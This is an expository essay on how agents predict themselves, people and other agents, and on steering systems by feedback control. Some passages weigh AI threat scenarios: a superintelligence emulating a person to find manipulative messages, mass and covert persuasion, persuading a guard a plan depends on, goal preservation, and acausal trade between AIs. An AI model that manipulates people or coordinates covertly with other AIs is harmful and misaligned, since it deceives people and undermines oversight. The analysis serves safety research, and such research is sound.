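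Self-AIXI considers many possible environments ν, as AIXI does, and also many possible policies π, which are rules for choosing actions. It gives each environment a weight w(ν) and each policy a weight ω(π), based on what has happened so far. The value of an action a is

Q(a) = Σ(π) Σ(ν) ω(π) × w(ν) × Q(π, ν, a)

Here Q(π, ν, a) is the agent's expected reward in environment ν if it takes action a now and follows policy π afterwards. Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest Q(a), then gives more weight to the policies that predicted that action. The formula compares the present options without using the probability that the agent will take each one, so Spohn could accept it.

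For example, suppose road A leads to a choice tomorrow between rewards of 10 and 0, while road B gives a guaranteed reward of 6. AIXI values road A at 10 because it assumes it will choose the 10 tomorrow. If Self-AIXI thinks it has only a 50 percent chance of choosing the 10, it values road A at 5 and takes road B. Once it has learned from similar choices that it picks the better reward 90 percent of the time, it values road A at 9 and takes it.

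Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI's performance approaches AIXI's in the long run. They also tested simplified versions of both agents in five environments. The self-predicting version did better in three and as well in the other two.

Their proof assumed that the agent's estimates would be reasonable even for actions it did not take, which they thought plausible but did not prove. This assumption could fail in the example. If Self-AIXI always takes road B and never faces a similar choice elsewhere, it may never learn that it would choose well on road A. Meulemans and colleagues later proved that Self-AIXI does not always converge to AIXI, whatever fixed number of steps it plans ahead before relying on self-prediction.

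*A Model-Free Universal AI* offers a repair similar to the remedy for the five-and-ten problem. If Self-AIXI sometimes acts at random, its performance eventually comes close to the best possible, and it can come closer with less randomness. The proof requires a grain of truth, meaning that the agent must assign the true hypothesis non-zero probability. This is demanding for Self-AIXI because some of its hypotheses are about its own policy, which itself depends on its hypotheses. Theorists can meet the condition with an idealized mathematical device that no ordinary computer can run. Even so, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* suggests that Self-AIXI arguably describes how people plan, since we make plans without knowing which strategy we will end up following.

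### How well language models predict themselves

Researchers can test self-prediction experimentally with language models. In one task from *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), a model has to predict the first, second or third word of its answer to a question. In another, which is close to Lloyd's problem, the model has to predict what it would conclude about an ethical dilemma after reasoning step by step, without doing the reasoning.

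Models have some ability to predict their own single answers. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Binder and colleagues, who trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. These models did better than other models trained to predict the same behaviour, which suggests that they had access to information about themselves that the others lacked. In a study by Laine and colleagues, several models predicted their own outputs fairly well, but when two rules fitted a situation equally well, they barely beat chance at predicting which one they would follow.

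Later evidence is less favourable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which models judged whether sentences were grammatical. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities for the sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports that, in the tests it examined, a simple classifier that saw only the input did as well as the model. A model could therefore pass such tests without examining its own workings.

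Models also misjudge whether they will succeed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to estimate their chances of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22 percent of the time predicted a success rate of 77 percent. Estimates made before the task tended to distinguish successes from failures better than estimates made after reviewing the finished work, although the difference was not always significant. The agents gave the most realistic estimates when asked to look for bugs in their work.

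The broadest study so far is *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026). The researchers gave nine language models nine tests of behaviour, running three of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning. One test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, in each of many school and university subjects. The model had to predict these rates, and the researchers calculated the correlation between its predictions and the actual rates, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

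| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing its past behaviour | 0.19 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
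| The measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

The last row shows that much of the behaviour was predictable, so Wolpert's and Lloyd's theorems do not explain the poor self-predictions. The models' predictions seem to reflect something about how AI systems behave in general and very little about how they differ from one another. Another model given the same record of past behaviour made better predictions than the model the record described, with a correlation of 0.28. Models also gave more flattering answers to questions about "you", predicting rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

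The three most advanced models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were not detectably better at describing themselves than the smaller ones, although the data could not rule out a small improvement. This matters for Bostrom's argument for goal preservation, which requires an agent to compare how it would act under different goals. A model could still do this by studying records of how similar systems behaved, but these results give little reason to think it could do so by introspection alone.

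Blandfort and Pawar also tried to teach four models about themselves by training them on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the kinds of behaviour in the records, but did not improve broadly on other kinds. The training also changed how the models behaved, so their new self-descriptions partly described the models as they were before training. Another round of training on the new behaviour could change it again. The process would settle only if it reached a self-description that stayed true after the model had learned it.

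## Predicting people and other predictors

An agent that acts among others has to predict them as well as itself. People may be hard to predict because their brains amplify tiny disturbances, and they can also hear a forecast and react to it. Another machine can also react to a forecast, and may be trying to predict the forecaster at the same time.

### Chaos in the brain

In AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), Heninger and Johnson collected evidence of chaos in nervous systems, from single cells to whole brains. In one group of connected neurons from guinea pigs, errors doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds. In human brains during epileptic seizures, they doubled every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Researchers disagree about whether normal brain activity is chaotic, because chaos is hard to distinguish from noise in recordings from electrodes on the scalp.

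The same tissue can switch between regular and chaotic behaviour. When a light flashes fewer than nine times a second, the retina responds in the same way to every flash. At higher rates the response repeats only every second flash, then only every fourth, and above 15 flashes a second it becomes chaotic. Wang reports a similar mixture in *A week in the life of the human brain*, which used electrodes inside the skulls of twenty people to record their brain activity for 3 to 12 days. The recordings showed stable states that predicted behaviour, with chaotic bursts when the behaviour changed.

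In AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), Heninger and Johnson argue that where a brain is chaotic, even the most exact copy that physics allows would stop matching the original within about a second. This would rule out one imagined form of manipulation, in which a superintelligence emulates a person, tries many messages on the emulation, and sends the real person whichever worked best. Steering a brain moment by moment would also be very hard, because a controller has to correct each deviation before it grows. If the deviations begin with the random motion of molecules, the corrections would have to be equally small and be made inside the brain.

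The figure of one second is a doubling time, so the prediction horizon also depends on how large the starting error is. An error of one part in a billion needs about 30 doublings to become large. That takes 0.15 to 0.3 seconds at the rate of the guinea pig neurons, but 9 to 15 seconds at the rate of a seizure. At either rate, the emulation would fail before the end of most conversations.

But a manipulator may not need to know exactly how someone will respond. If one message persuades similar people 70 percent of the time and another only 40 percent, the first is the better choice however chaotic the brain is. Heninger and Johnson accept that such statistical predictions may be possible, and compare them to weather forecasting, where averages of past weather do better than a detailed model for forecasts far enough ahead. They leave open whether the odds of each response also change chaotically.

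### Simulating one person

A digital twin is a language model given detailed information about a real person and asked to answer questions as that person would. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then tested both the people and their twins in 19 new studies. The average correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was only 0.20. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the twins' accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.746 for twins given only demographic facts, such as age and political party, and 0.629 for random answers.

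Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had more success with survey questions. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and also had them complete surveys and play games for real money. The results below come from a later version of the study, which used Claude Opus 5.5.

| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers matched | Average error in the games, from 0 to 1 |
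|---|---|---|
| The group's most common answer or average choice | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| The person's demographics | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| The person's interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

On the survey, detailed information about people closed about two thirds of the gap between guessing the most common answer and matching people as well as they matched themselves. Most of that gain took only a little information, since removing 80 percent of each interview lowered accuracy from 69.4 to 67.1 percent when the model had only the interviews. The survey questions may also have been easier than the new situations in Peng and colleagues' study, because the interviews gave the model a basis for inferring about four answers in ten.

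In the games, the model's predictions were no better than assuming that everyone would make the average choice. Chaos cannot explain this failure, because people's own choices two weeks apart had a correlation of 0.90, so the differences between people were stable enough to predict. Park and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's tendency to expect people to act more rationally than they do. Average error can hide such failures. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested predictions of personality, notes that a model can keep its average error low by staying close to what is typical of the population.

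### Predicting what usually works

Language models are better at predicting how a message or policy will change a group's average response. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, published in 2026, tested GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments with 119,330 American participants. The model simulated people's answers under each condition, and the researchers compared the averages. Its predictions were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, though it overestimated the size of the effects. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 between the predicted and actual effects.

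Newer models can forecast the size of an effect too. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the plans of economics studies whose results came out after the models' training data ended. GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, a unit based on how much an outcome varies between people. Using the average effect from the other studies as the forecast gave a median error of 0.082. The models' stated ranges also contained the true result about as often as their stated confidence implied.

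Simulating individuals and averaging their answers may work less well than forecasting an intervention's effect directly. When Park and colleagues simulated five experiments this way, the predicted effects were typically about five times too large, although their relative sizes were roughly right. Such predictions could be good enough for choosing between messages, but not for estimating how many people a message would persuade. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) similarly distinguishes producing realistic answers from predicting what an intervention will do.

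Experiments also suggest that detailed knowledge of the listener adds little to persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 models discussed political issues with 76,977 people. Information about the listener increased the change in opinion by 0.43 percentage points on average, and never by more than one point. Telling the model to use facts and evidence had a larger effect, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could.

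The researchers also tried something close to the imagined emulation method. They trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change the listener's mind. At every turn, the persuading AI generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points for two openly available models but only about 0.6 points for more advanced commercial ones, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar.

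Other studies have found larger benefits from personalization. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites an experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which personalization raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2 percent. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the findings so far as conflicting.

AI can already out-persuade experts without simulating anyone. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), models changed opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did. But when the models had to write messages of human length at human speed, they did no better than debaters who had practised against them. Their advantage seems to have come from giving more information faster.

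Covert persuasion has been much weaker than open persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot that argued against its users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. After eight weeks, the chatbot had moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. The policy never came up in conversation for 40% of the people who used the covert version.

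A future AI might find better methods than these. But the results suggest that an AI's inability to emulate a brain is a weak safeguard against mass persuasion, because mass persuasion depends mostly on average responses. It gives more protection when a plan depends on one particular person. A message that works on 60 percent of people will persuade about 600 out of a thousand, but it has a 40 percent chance of failing on a guard whose help the plan requires.

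### Forecasts that change what they predict

People can also react to a forecast about themselves. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a public forecast can still come true if the forecaster allows for this reaction. That year Herbert Simon made the same argument about election forecasts.

Suppose a radio station forecasts the share of drivers who will take a bridge instead of a tunnel. If it announces a share p, the share who actually take the bridge is

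f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p

If the station forecasts an empty bridge, 80 percent of drivers take it. If it forecasts 80 percent, many drivers choose the tunnel and only 32 percent take the bridge. If it forecasts 50 percent, 50 percent take the bridge (0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5), so the forecast is right. If f(p) is the share of drivers who take the bridge after a forecast of p, then a value that satisfies f(p) = p is called a fixed point.

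The station can find the fixed point without knowing the formula. If it starts by announcing 80 percent, then each day announces the share who took the bridge the day before, its forecasts will be 80, 32, 61, 44 and 54 percent, each closer to 50 than the last. If people reacted more strongly to the forecast, this method could overshoot further each time, even though a correct forecast still existed.

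A fixed point must exist if the reaction is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in behaviour. Shares run from 0 to 1, so f(p) − p cannot be negative when p is 0 or positive when p is 1. Since f(p) − p is also continuous, it must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for forecasts of several quantities.

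If people's reaction to a forecast changes abruptly at some threshold, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose every driver takes the bridge when the forecast is below 50 percent, and nobody does when it is 50 percent or more. Every forecast is then wrong, as with the machine that always presses the other button. Real drivers usually have different thresholds, so the total number taking the bridge changes gradually even though each driver switches suddenly.

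There may also be several fixed points. A forecast that a bank will fail can make depositors withdraw their money and cause the failure, while a forecast that it will survive can also come true. A trusted forecaster can therefore influence the outcome by choosing which correct forecast to publish.

### When both sides are predicting

In the game of matching pennies, Ana and Ben each show heads or tails. Ana wins if the coins match, and Ben wins if they differ. If Ana expects Ben to show heads, she shows heads. If Ben expects this, he shows tails, and if Ana expects that, she shows tails too, and this reasoning can continue indefinitely.

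In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer found conditions under which players who meet repeatedly can escape this regress. Each player assigns probabilities to the other's possible strategies, updates them after each round, and chooses the best response to those beliefs. If each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that they give the other's real strategy a non-zero probability, the players' predictions become accurate. Their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which neither could gain by changing strategy alone. In matching pennies, the equilibrium is for both players to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability.

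Meulemans and colleagues explain why this condition is hard to meet. Ana's best response may not be among the strategies Ben has considered. If Ben adds it to his list, his beliefs change, and his own best response may change too. That new response may be missing from Ana's list, and adding it could change her strategy again. The players need lists that already include the best responses to beliefs based on those lists, which is another fixed point.

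John Nachbar proved in 1997 that in many games, broad and natural lists of strategies cannot have this property. For a simple case, leave out strategies that use chance and suppose Ana can learn to predict any strategy that a computer could follow. By Putnam's diagonal argument, her best strategy cannot be computable. If it were, a program could run a copy of it, always show the opposite coin and beat her every time. So if Ben considers only computable strategies, his list leaves out the one Ana uses.

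Dean Foster and Peyton Young found a different obstacle in 2001. Suppose each player is unsure exactly how much the other values winning with heads or tails. A perfectly rational player has a reason to choose at random only when both options look exactly equal, and small differences in value almost always make one look better, so the player almost always makes a definite choice. If the opponent learns to predict that choice and reacts, the player has a reason to change it, which would make the prediction wrong. Foster and Young proved that in some games of this kind, the players will keep making badly wrong predictions part of the time, whatever learning rule they use.

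Less perfect players can do better than this. In 2003 Foster and Young studied players who test simple hypotheses about each other, replace those that fail, and choose nearly optimal responses, and who can therefore stay close to equilibrium most of the time. The impossibility results also depend on conflict between the players. Drivers can easily learn to predict which side of the road others will use, because nobody gains from being unpredictable.

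### Reflective oracles

A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced the idea in 2015. A user gives the oracle a program and a number q and asks whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than q.

- If the probability is greater than q, the oracle answers yes.
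- If it is less than q, the oracle answers no.
- If it is exactly q, the oracle may answer at random, with whatever odds keep its answers consistent.

Suppose a program queries an oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle returns yes with probability y, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − y. If y is less than ½, the program outputs 1 more than half the time, so the oracle should always return yes, which would make y equal to 1. If y is greater than ½, the oracle should always return no, which would make y equal to 0. Both cases are contradictory, so y must be ½. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the rules allow the oracle to answer at random.

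The station had no correct forecast because of a jump, which the oracle's random answer fills. The oracle avoids contradiction because it never has to predict how its own coin will land. If Ana and Ben both ask the oracle whether heads or tails is the better choice, its answers can make each of them choose heads half the time. They then reach the equilibrium, even though neither has a reason of their own to choose heads and tails equally often.

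With such an oracle, AIXI-like agents can consider possible worlds with other agents of the same kind, so their beliefs contain a grain of truth. But all the agents have to use the same oracle, and no ordinary computer can run it, although a limit-computable version exists.

### Twins that cooperate

Meulemans and colleagues use a similar fixed point in their theory of embedded agents. Each agent considers many possible universes that include the agent itself, so learning about its own actions can change its beliefs about everything else. For example, an agent that discovers it tends to cooperate may conclude that similar agents do too.

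They measure this link with the formula

S = log₂ [w(λ) / (w(π) × w(ν))]

Here w(λ) is the agent's initial probability for a complete universe λ. The policy π is the agent's part of that universe and ν is everything else, with initial probabilities w(π) and w(ν). If the agent treats π and ν as independent, S is 0. If S is 10, the agent considers π and ν together about 1,000 times as likely as it would if they were independent.

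Solomonoff's weights favor short programs, which creates such links between agents. If describing one agent takes 1,000 bits, describing two unrelated agents takes about 2,000, but describing one and adding that the other is a copy takes little more than 1,000. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the average link is always positive under these weights. The link can help an agent predict others in unfamiliar situations, though the paper also gives examples in which it doesn't change the predictions.

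The link matters most in a version of the prisoner's dilemma where the two players are identical copies of an AI. Each player receives these rewards:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

An agent that treats its copy's choice as independent of its own will defect, because defecting always earns one more. Meulemans and colleagues' agents instead use evidential decision theory, which treats an action as evidence about the rest of the world. Suppose an agent believes that the other player will make the same choice as it does with probability s, whichever choice that is. The expected rewards are

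- Cooperate: 2s
- Defect: s + 3(1 − s) = 3 − 2s

Cooperating is better when s is greater than ¾. For a perfect copy, s is 1, so cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1. Causal decision theorists reject this argument because the agent's choice does not cause its copy's choice.

The theory also requires each agent to assign a non-zero probability to every available action, which avoids the undefined 0/0 in the five-and-ten problem. If the agents' beliefs also contain a grain of truth, their behaviour approaches a state in which each does nearly the best it can according to its own beliefs. But those beliefs include what would happen after actions the agent never takes, so they may stay wrong. The theory allows twins to cooperate but doesn't guarantee that all similar agents will.

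Meulemans and colleagues designed a universal predictor to provide the grain of truth. It can consider universes containing agents that use the same predictor. They proved that it exists, but its hypotheses include every computable universe, so by Putnam's diagonal argument no computer can run it. A simpler agent called joint AIXI also predicts both its own actions and its observations, but its hypotheses do not include its own behaviour, and it fails to learn some sequences.

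### Cooperation without prediction or contact

Some forms of cooperation need much less than a universal predictor. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied programs that can read each other's code before they act. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself just has to compare the other program's code with its own. This cooperation is fragile, because one extra space in either program's code would prevent it.

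In 2014, Mihály Bárász and colleagues described a more flexible method, in which a program cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. When two such programs meet, a proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate. Löb's theorem, which also explains the agent's mistake in the five-and-ten problem, implies that such a proof exists. The programs find it without simulating each other, so neither has to simulate the other simulating it.

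Acausal trade is a proposed form of cooperation between agents that cannot communicate or affect each other. Each does something the other wants because it predicts that the other will do the same. Heninger and Johnson doubt that this would often work, because each agent has to predict that the other will reciprocate. Neither agent can predict this reliably if chaos determines the other's choice. They think agents could still follow shared norms that do not depend on detailed models of one another.

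Chaos gives more reason to doubt predictions of people than of machines. *Chaos in Humans* points out that engineers design computers so that tiny disturbances do not flip bits, and the same program started from the same state gives the same result. Chaos in brains is therefore no obstacle to trade between two copies of a program. Even for people, prediction need not be exact. In the example above, cooperation breaks even at a 75 percent chance of matching choices, and this threshold would fall to about 61 percent if mutual cooperation paid 2.9 instead of 2. Wolpert's theorem on mutual inference rules out guaranteed accuracy but not high accuracy, so it is not a barrier either.

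A bigger difficulty is that agents with no contact cannot learn about each other from experience. Kalai and Lehrer's players improve their predictions by watching many rounds of play, and Tennenholtz's programs can read each other's code. An acausal trader has only its initial assumptions about what kinds of agents exist and how they reason. Two traders with different assumptions could each be confident that the other will cooperate, and if either was wrong, it would never find out.

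## Reaching goals without exact forecasts

An agent that can measure what a system does and respond often does not need a long forecast. A driver cannot predict every gust and bump over the next hour, but still reaches the right exit by making small steering corrections. One reader similarly replied to Heninger and Johnson that people cope with chaotic weather partly by finding ways to handle whatever weather comes.

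Engineers call this feedback control, which means steering by repeatedly measuring the result and correcting it, without one long forecast.

### Correcting an error before it grows

Suppose a machine starts 1 mm away from its target. The error doubles every second, and vibration adds up to 1 mm more. In the worst case,

new error = 2 × old error + 1

Now suppose a controller measures the error at the start of each second and removes 90 percent of it before it can double:

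new error = 2 × (0.1 × old error) + 1

| Time | Error if left alone | Error with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 mm | 1 mm |
| 1 second | 3 mm | 1.2 mm |
| 2 seconds | 7 mm | 1.24 mm |
| 10 seconds | 2 metres | 1.25 mm |
| 20 seconds | 2 kilometres | 1.25 mm |

The controller only has to remove errors faster than they grow, and it never predicts the vibration. It must correct more than half of each error if errors double at each step, and more than four fifths if they grow fivefold, as in Heninger's pinball.

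The measurements can be very crude. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, proved that if errors grow by a factor of less than two per step, one bit per step is enough to stabilize the system. The bit can indicate which side of the target the system is on.

For example, suppose errors grow by a factor of 1.5, disturbances add at most 1, and the current error is at most 4. The controller always pushes 3 units towards the target. If the system is to the right of the target, growth puts it 0 to 6 units to the right, and the push leaves it within 3 units of the target on either side. After the next disturbance the error is again at most 4, so the controller can repeat this forever.

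If errors double at each step, one bit is no longer enough and the controller needs at least three possible messages. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* helps explain why: each bit a controller gathers can reduce the uncertainty about a system by at most one bit more than the controller could achieve without measuring. Doubling an error adds one bit of uncertainty, so a one-bit measurement can only offset the doubling, with nothing left to correct new disturbances.

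Steering therefore still requires information, but an agent can gather it over time. Forecasting a system through 100 doublings would require an impossibly precise first measurement. Steering the system for the same period requires at least as much information in total, but the agent can collect it in 100 rough measurements.

### Holding a chaotic system in place

Chaotic systems can be surprisingly easy to steer because small pushes have large effects. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, showed how to use this. A chaotic system typically has infinitely many periodic orbits, which are patterns of motion that would repeat forever if nothing disturbed them. The orbits are unstable, so the system follows one for a while and then drifts away. Their method holds it on a chosen orbit:

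1. Record the system's behaviour and find some of its periodic orbits.
2. Choose the orbit that gives the best performance.
3. Measure how quickly the system leaves that orbit, and how the orbit shifts when some adjustable setting changes slightly.
4. Wait until the system happens to pass close to the orbit.
5. On each pass, change the setting just enough to send the system back towards the orbit.

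The fish pond gives a simple example. In the equation xₙ₊₁ = 4xₙ(1 − xₙ), a population of exactly 0.75 stays at 0.75, but any small deviation doubles each week. Suppose the population is 0.76 and the pond's keeper can slightly alter the growth rate, which is normally 4. If the keeper does nothing, the population next week will be about 0.730, which is twice as far from 0.75 and on the other side. If the keeper raises the growth rate to 4.107 for one week, the population will be about 0.749. The keeper can repeat this every week with smaller and smaller changes.

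However, if the keeper can change the growth rate by only about 3 percent, the method works only when the population is within about 0.01 of the target. The population is that close in about 1.5 percent of weeks, so the keeper could easily wait more than a year to begin. For the systems that Ott and colleagues analysed, halving the largest allowed adjustment more than doubles the average wait.

Random noise can also knock the system off the orbit, after which it wanders chaotically until it comes close to the orbit again. The method is useful only if this is rare.

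The agent can learn all it needs from measurements, without knowing the system's equations. Experimenters soon used the method to switch a real chaotic system between two of its orbits at will. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) applies feedback to a much more complicated case, reducing the drag of a turbulent flow by acting on the fluid at a wall, which doesn't require predicting the path of each eddy.

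### A pendulum that stays upright

Some methods of steering need no measurement at all. A pendulum balanced upright normally falls at the slightest touch, but it can stay up if its pivot vibrates up and down fast enough. Krondorfer, Kainz and colleagues (2025), in *Kapitza's Pendulum as a Classical Prelude to Floquet-Magnus Theory*, derive the condition for small, fast vibrations:

(Aω / ℓ)² > 2g / ℓ

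Here A is how far the pivot moves from its central position, ω is the vibration frequency in radians per second, ℓ is the length of the rod and g is the acceleration due to gravity. In their example, the rod is 1 metre long, the pivot moves 5 mm each way, and ω is 1,000, or about 159 vibrations per second. The left side is 25 and the right side is 19.6, so the pendulum stays up. At 127 vibrations per second, the left side would be 16, so the pendulum would fall.

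If the pendulum leans slightly, the vibration pushes it both towards and away from upright. The pushes towards upright have slightly more leverage, so on average they bring the pendulum back without a sensor to detect which way it is leaning.

The same principle traps charged particles in mass spectrometers and some quantum computers. *Optimal dynamical stabilization* (Lazarus and Trélat, 2025) calculates the least effort that such methods need and tests the theory by using short magnetic pulses to keep a compass needle pointing the wrong way. The pulses could be far apart, but only a very narrow range of pulse lengths worked. An agent that steers a system without measuring it along the way may have to know the system very well beforehand.

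### Making the environment easier to control

The vibrating pivot changes the system so that it corrects itself. People often do this on a larger scale. A railway track removes most of the uncertainty about where a train will go, and a greenhouse lets a farmer grow tomatoes without knowing next month's weather.

Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, show why such changes can matter more than a cleverer controller. A person balancing a stick on one hand reacts about 0.3 seconds late and cannot see its position perfectly. In the worst case, the hand's corrections turn a small error in seeing the stick into a larger movement of the stick. For someone who watches the top of a light stick, the movement is at least

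e^(τp)

times as large as the error. Here τ is the delay and p is the rate at which the stick falls away from upright, roughly √(g/ℓ) for a stick of length ℓ in their model.

| Stick length in the model | Point watched | Smallest possible worst-case amplification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | Top | 2.6 |
| 25 cm | Top | 6.7 |
| 1 metre | Halfway up | 16 |

These limits apply to every controller with the same delay, however intelligent it is. The person can do better by using a longer stick, watching a better point or reacting faster. Redesigning the environment is thus a substitute for both prediction and skill, but it requires the power to make changes, which may be expensive.

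### Planning a few steps and replanning

Feedback can also correct a plan. An agent with a model of its environment can plan a few steps ahead, take the first step, observe the result and plan again. Engineers call this receding-horizon planning. Each observation replaces part of the old forecast, so the model's errors have less time to build up.

Planning over a short horizon takes less computation. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, found that it can also produce better decisions than planning over a long one when the agent has learned its model from limited data.

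They generated 1,000 random decision problems, each with 10 states and two possible actions in each state. The agent's score gave a reward t steps away a weight of 0.99ᵗ, so rewards mattered up to about 100 steps ahead. The agent estimated the effects of its actions from 5 to 50 short sequences of random moves. It then planned with a weight of γᵗ instead, which corresponds to a horizon of roughly

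H = 1 / (1 − γ)

The best value of γ rose as the agent got more data, but even with 50 sequences it averaged no more than about 0.65, a horizon of about three steps.

The reason is overfitting. An agent with two actions in each of 10 states has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible policies. If it knows the rewards and looks only at the next one, a single policy is best whatever it believes about the effects of its actions. If it looks far enough ahead, at least 256 policies could be best, depending on those beliefs. With more policies that could be best, it is more likely to choose one that looks good only because of errors in its model.

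Jiang and colleagues also proved a limit on how much reward the agent can lose. One part of it comes from ignoring distant rewards, and shrinks as the horizon grows. The other comes from errors in the model and grows at least in proportion to

H² / √n

where n is the number of observations of each action in each state. To double the horizon without increasing this second part, the agent needs at least 16 times as much data.

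Something similar happens when the model is accurate but the agent has too little time to search it. In one experiment, a program replanned from its current state by simulating possible futures. Whether it ran 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulations, it did best when it looked an intermediate number of steps ahead, and the best number of steps rose with the number of simulations.

Later work adapts the horizon to the situation. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent that learns how quickly its model's errors build up around each state, and plans further ahead where the model is more reliable. The agent learned more efficiently than the methods it was compared with. *When to Trust Your Model*, from the same year, uses a group of neural network models to train a policy instead of planning again at every step. It keeps simulated sequences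 short and starts them from states the agent has actually visited.

Short horizons are not always better. The random problems had rewards in every state, so an agent could learn something useful by looking only a few steps ahead. In a maze with one reward at the exit, a three-step planner would have no basis for choosing a path until it was within three steps of the exit. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, examines which features of a problem limit the loss from short-horizon planning when the model is accurate.

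### Running experiments

An agent can also improve its model by trying things out. Suppose an engineer cannot calculate which of 1,000 valve settings gives the right pressure, but can test a setting and see whether the pressure is too high or too low. The engineer can find the right setting in ten tests by trying the middle of the remaining range each time.

Experiments are less efficient when a failure gives no hint about what to try next. They also take time and materials, and a result from a small trial may not hold on a larger scale. The agent must also be able to survive the failures. An engineer can burst a few test pipes to find a safe pressure, but cannot test a city's only dam to the point of collapse.

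### When steering fails

Steering an unstable system requires frequent measurements, fast action and enough force. If any of these is missing, more intelligence may not help.

Delay is especially harmful. If errors double every second and each correction arrives ten seconds late, a 1 mm disturbance grows to about a metre before the controller can correct it. To respond sooner, the controller has to predict the error. *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* (Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis, 1994) adapts the method of Ott and colleagues to systems too fast for the usual version by calculating each push one or more cycles ahead. The controller therefore still needs a forecast, but only one that covers the delay. Steering is hardest when the delay is longer than the prediction horizon.

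A controller with limited force cannot recover once the error grows too large. Suppose the error doubles at each step, and the controller can then reduce it by at most 10 units. An error of 9 doubles to 18, and the controller reduces it to 8. The next errors are 6 and 2. But an error of 11 becomes 12, then 14, then 18, and keeps growing even when the controller uses its full force.

*Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 2003) warns control engineers that feedback stabilizes an unstable system only within a limited region, and that a controller failure can be disastrous. Its examples include the 1986 Chernobyl accident and the 1989 crash of a prototype Gripen fighter during an early test flight. Stein held control systems partly responsible for both.

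Rare, large shocks can push a system out of the region where normal corrections work. Kostina and colleagues give their controller an emergency mode for these cases. The controller stops pushing, searches wider and wider ranges until it finds the system, and then brings the system back. This works in their model because the controller can push as hard as it needs to and nothing breaks in the meantime, but real systems may not meet either condition.

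Feedback doesn't help with a single act that the agent cannot correct. A spacecraft can adjust its course on the way to Mars, but someone throwing a ball has to aim correctly at the start. Practice helps only if the situation will come up again. Feedback also fails when results take too long to appear. If a policy's effects become visible only after 30 years, its designers cannot use them to correct next year's decisions.

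Other agents may also be steering the same system. Another reader of Heninger and Johnson's post pointed out that a less intelligent controller can cancel a more intelligent agent's influence if the controller measures and responds more quickly. For example, a planner that intervenes once a month would have difficulty moving a system that someone else corrects every hour.

### Traces and continued access

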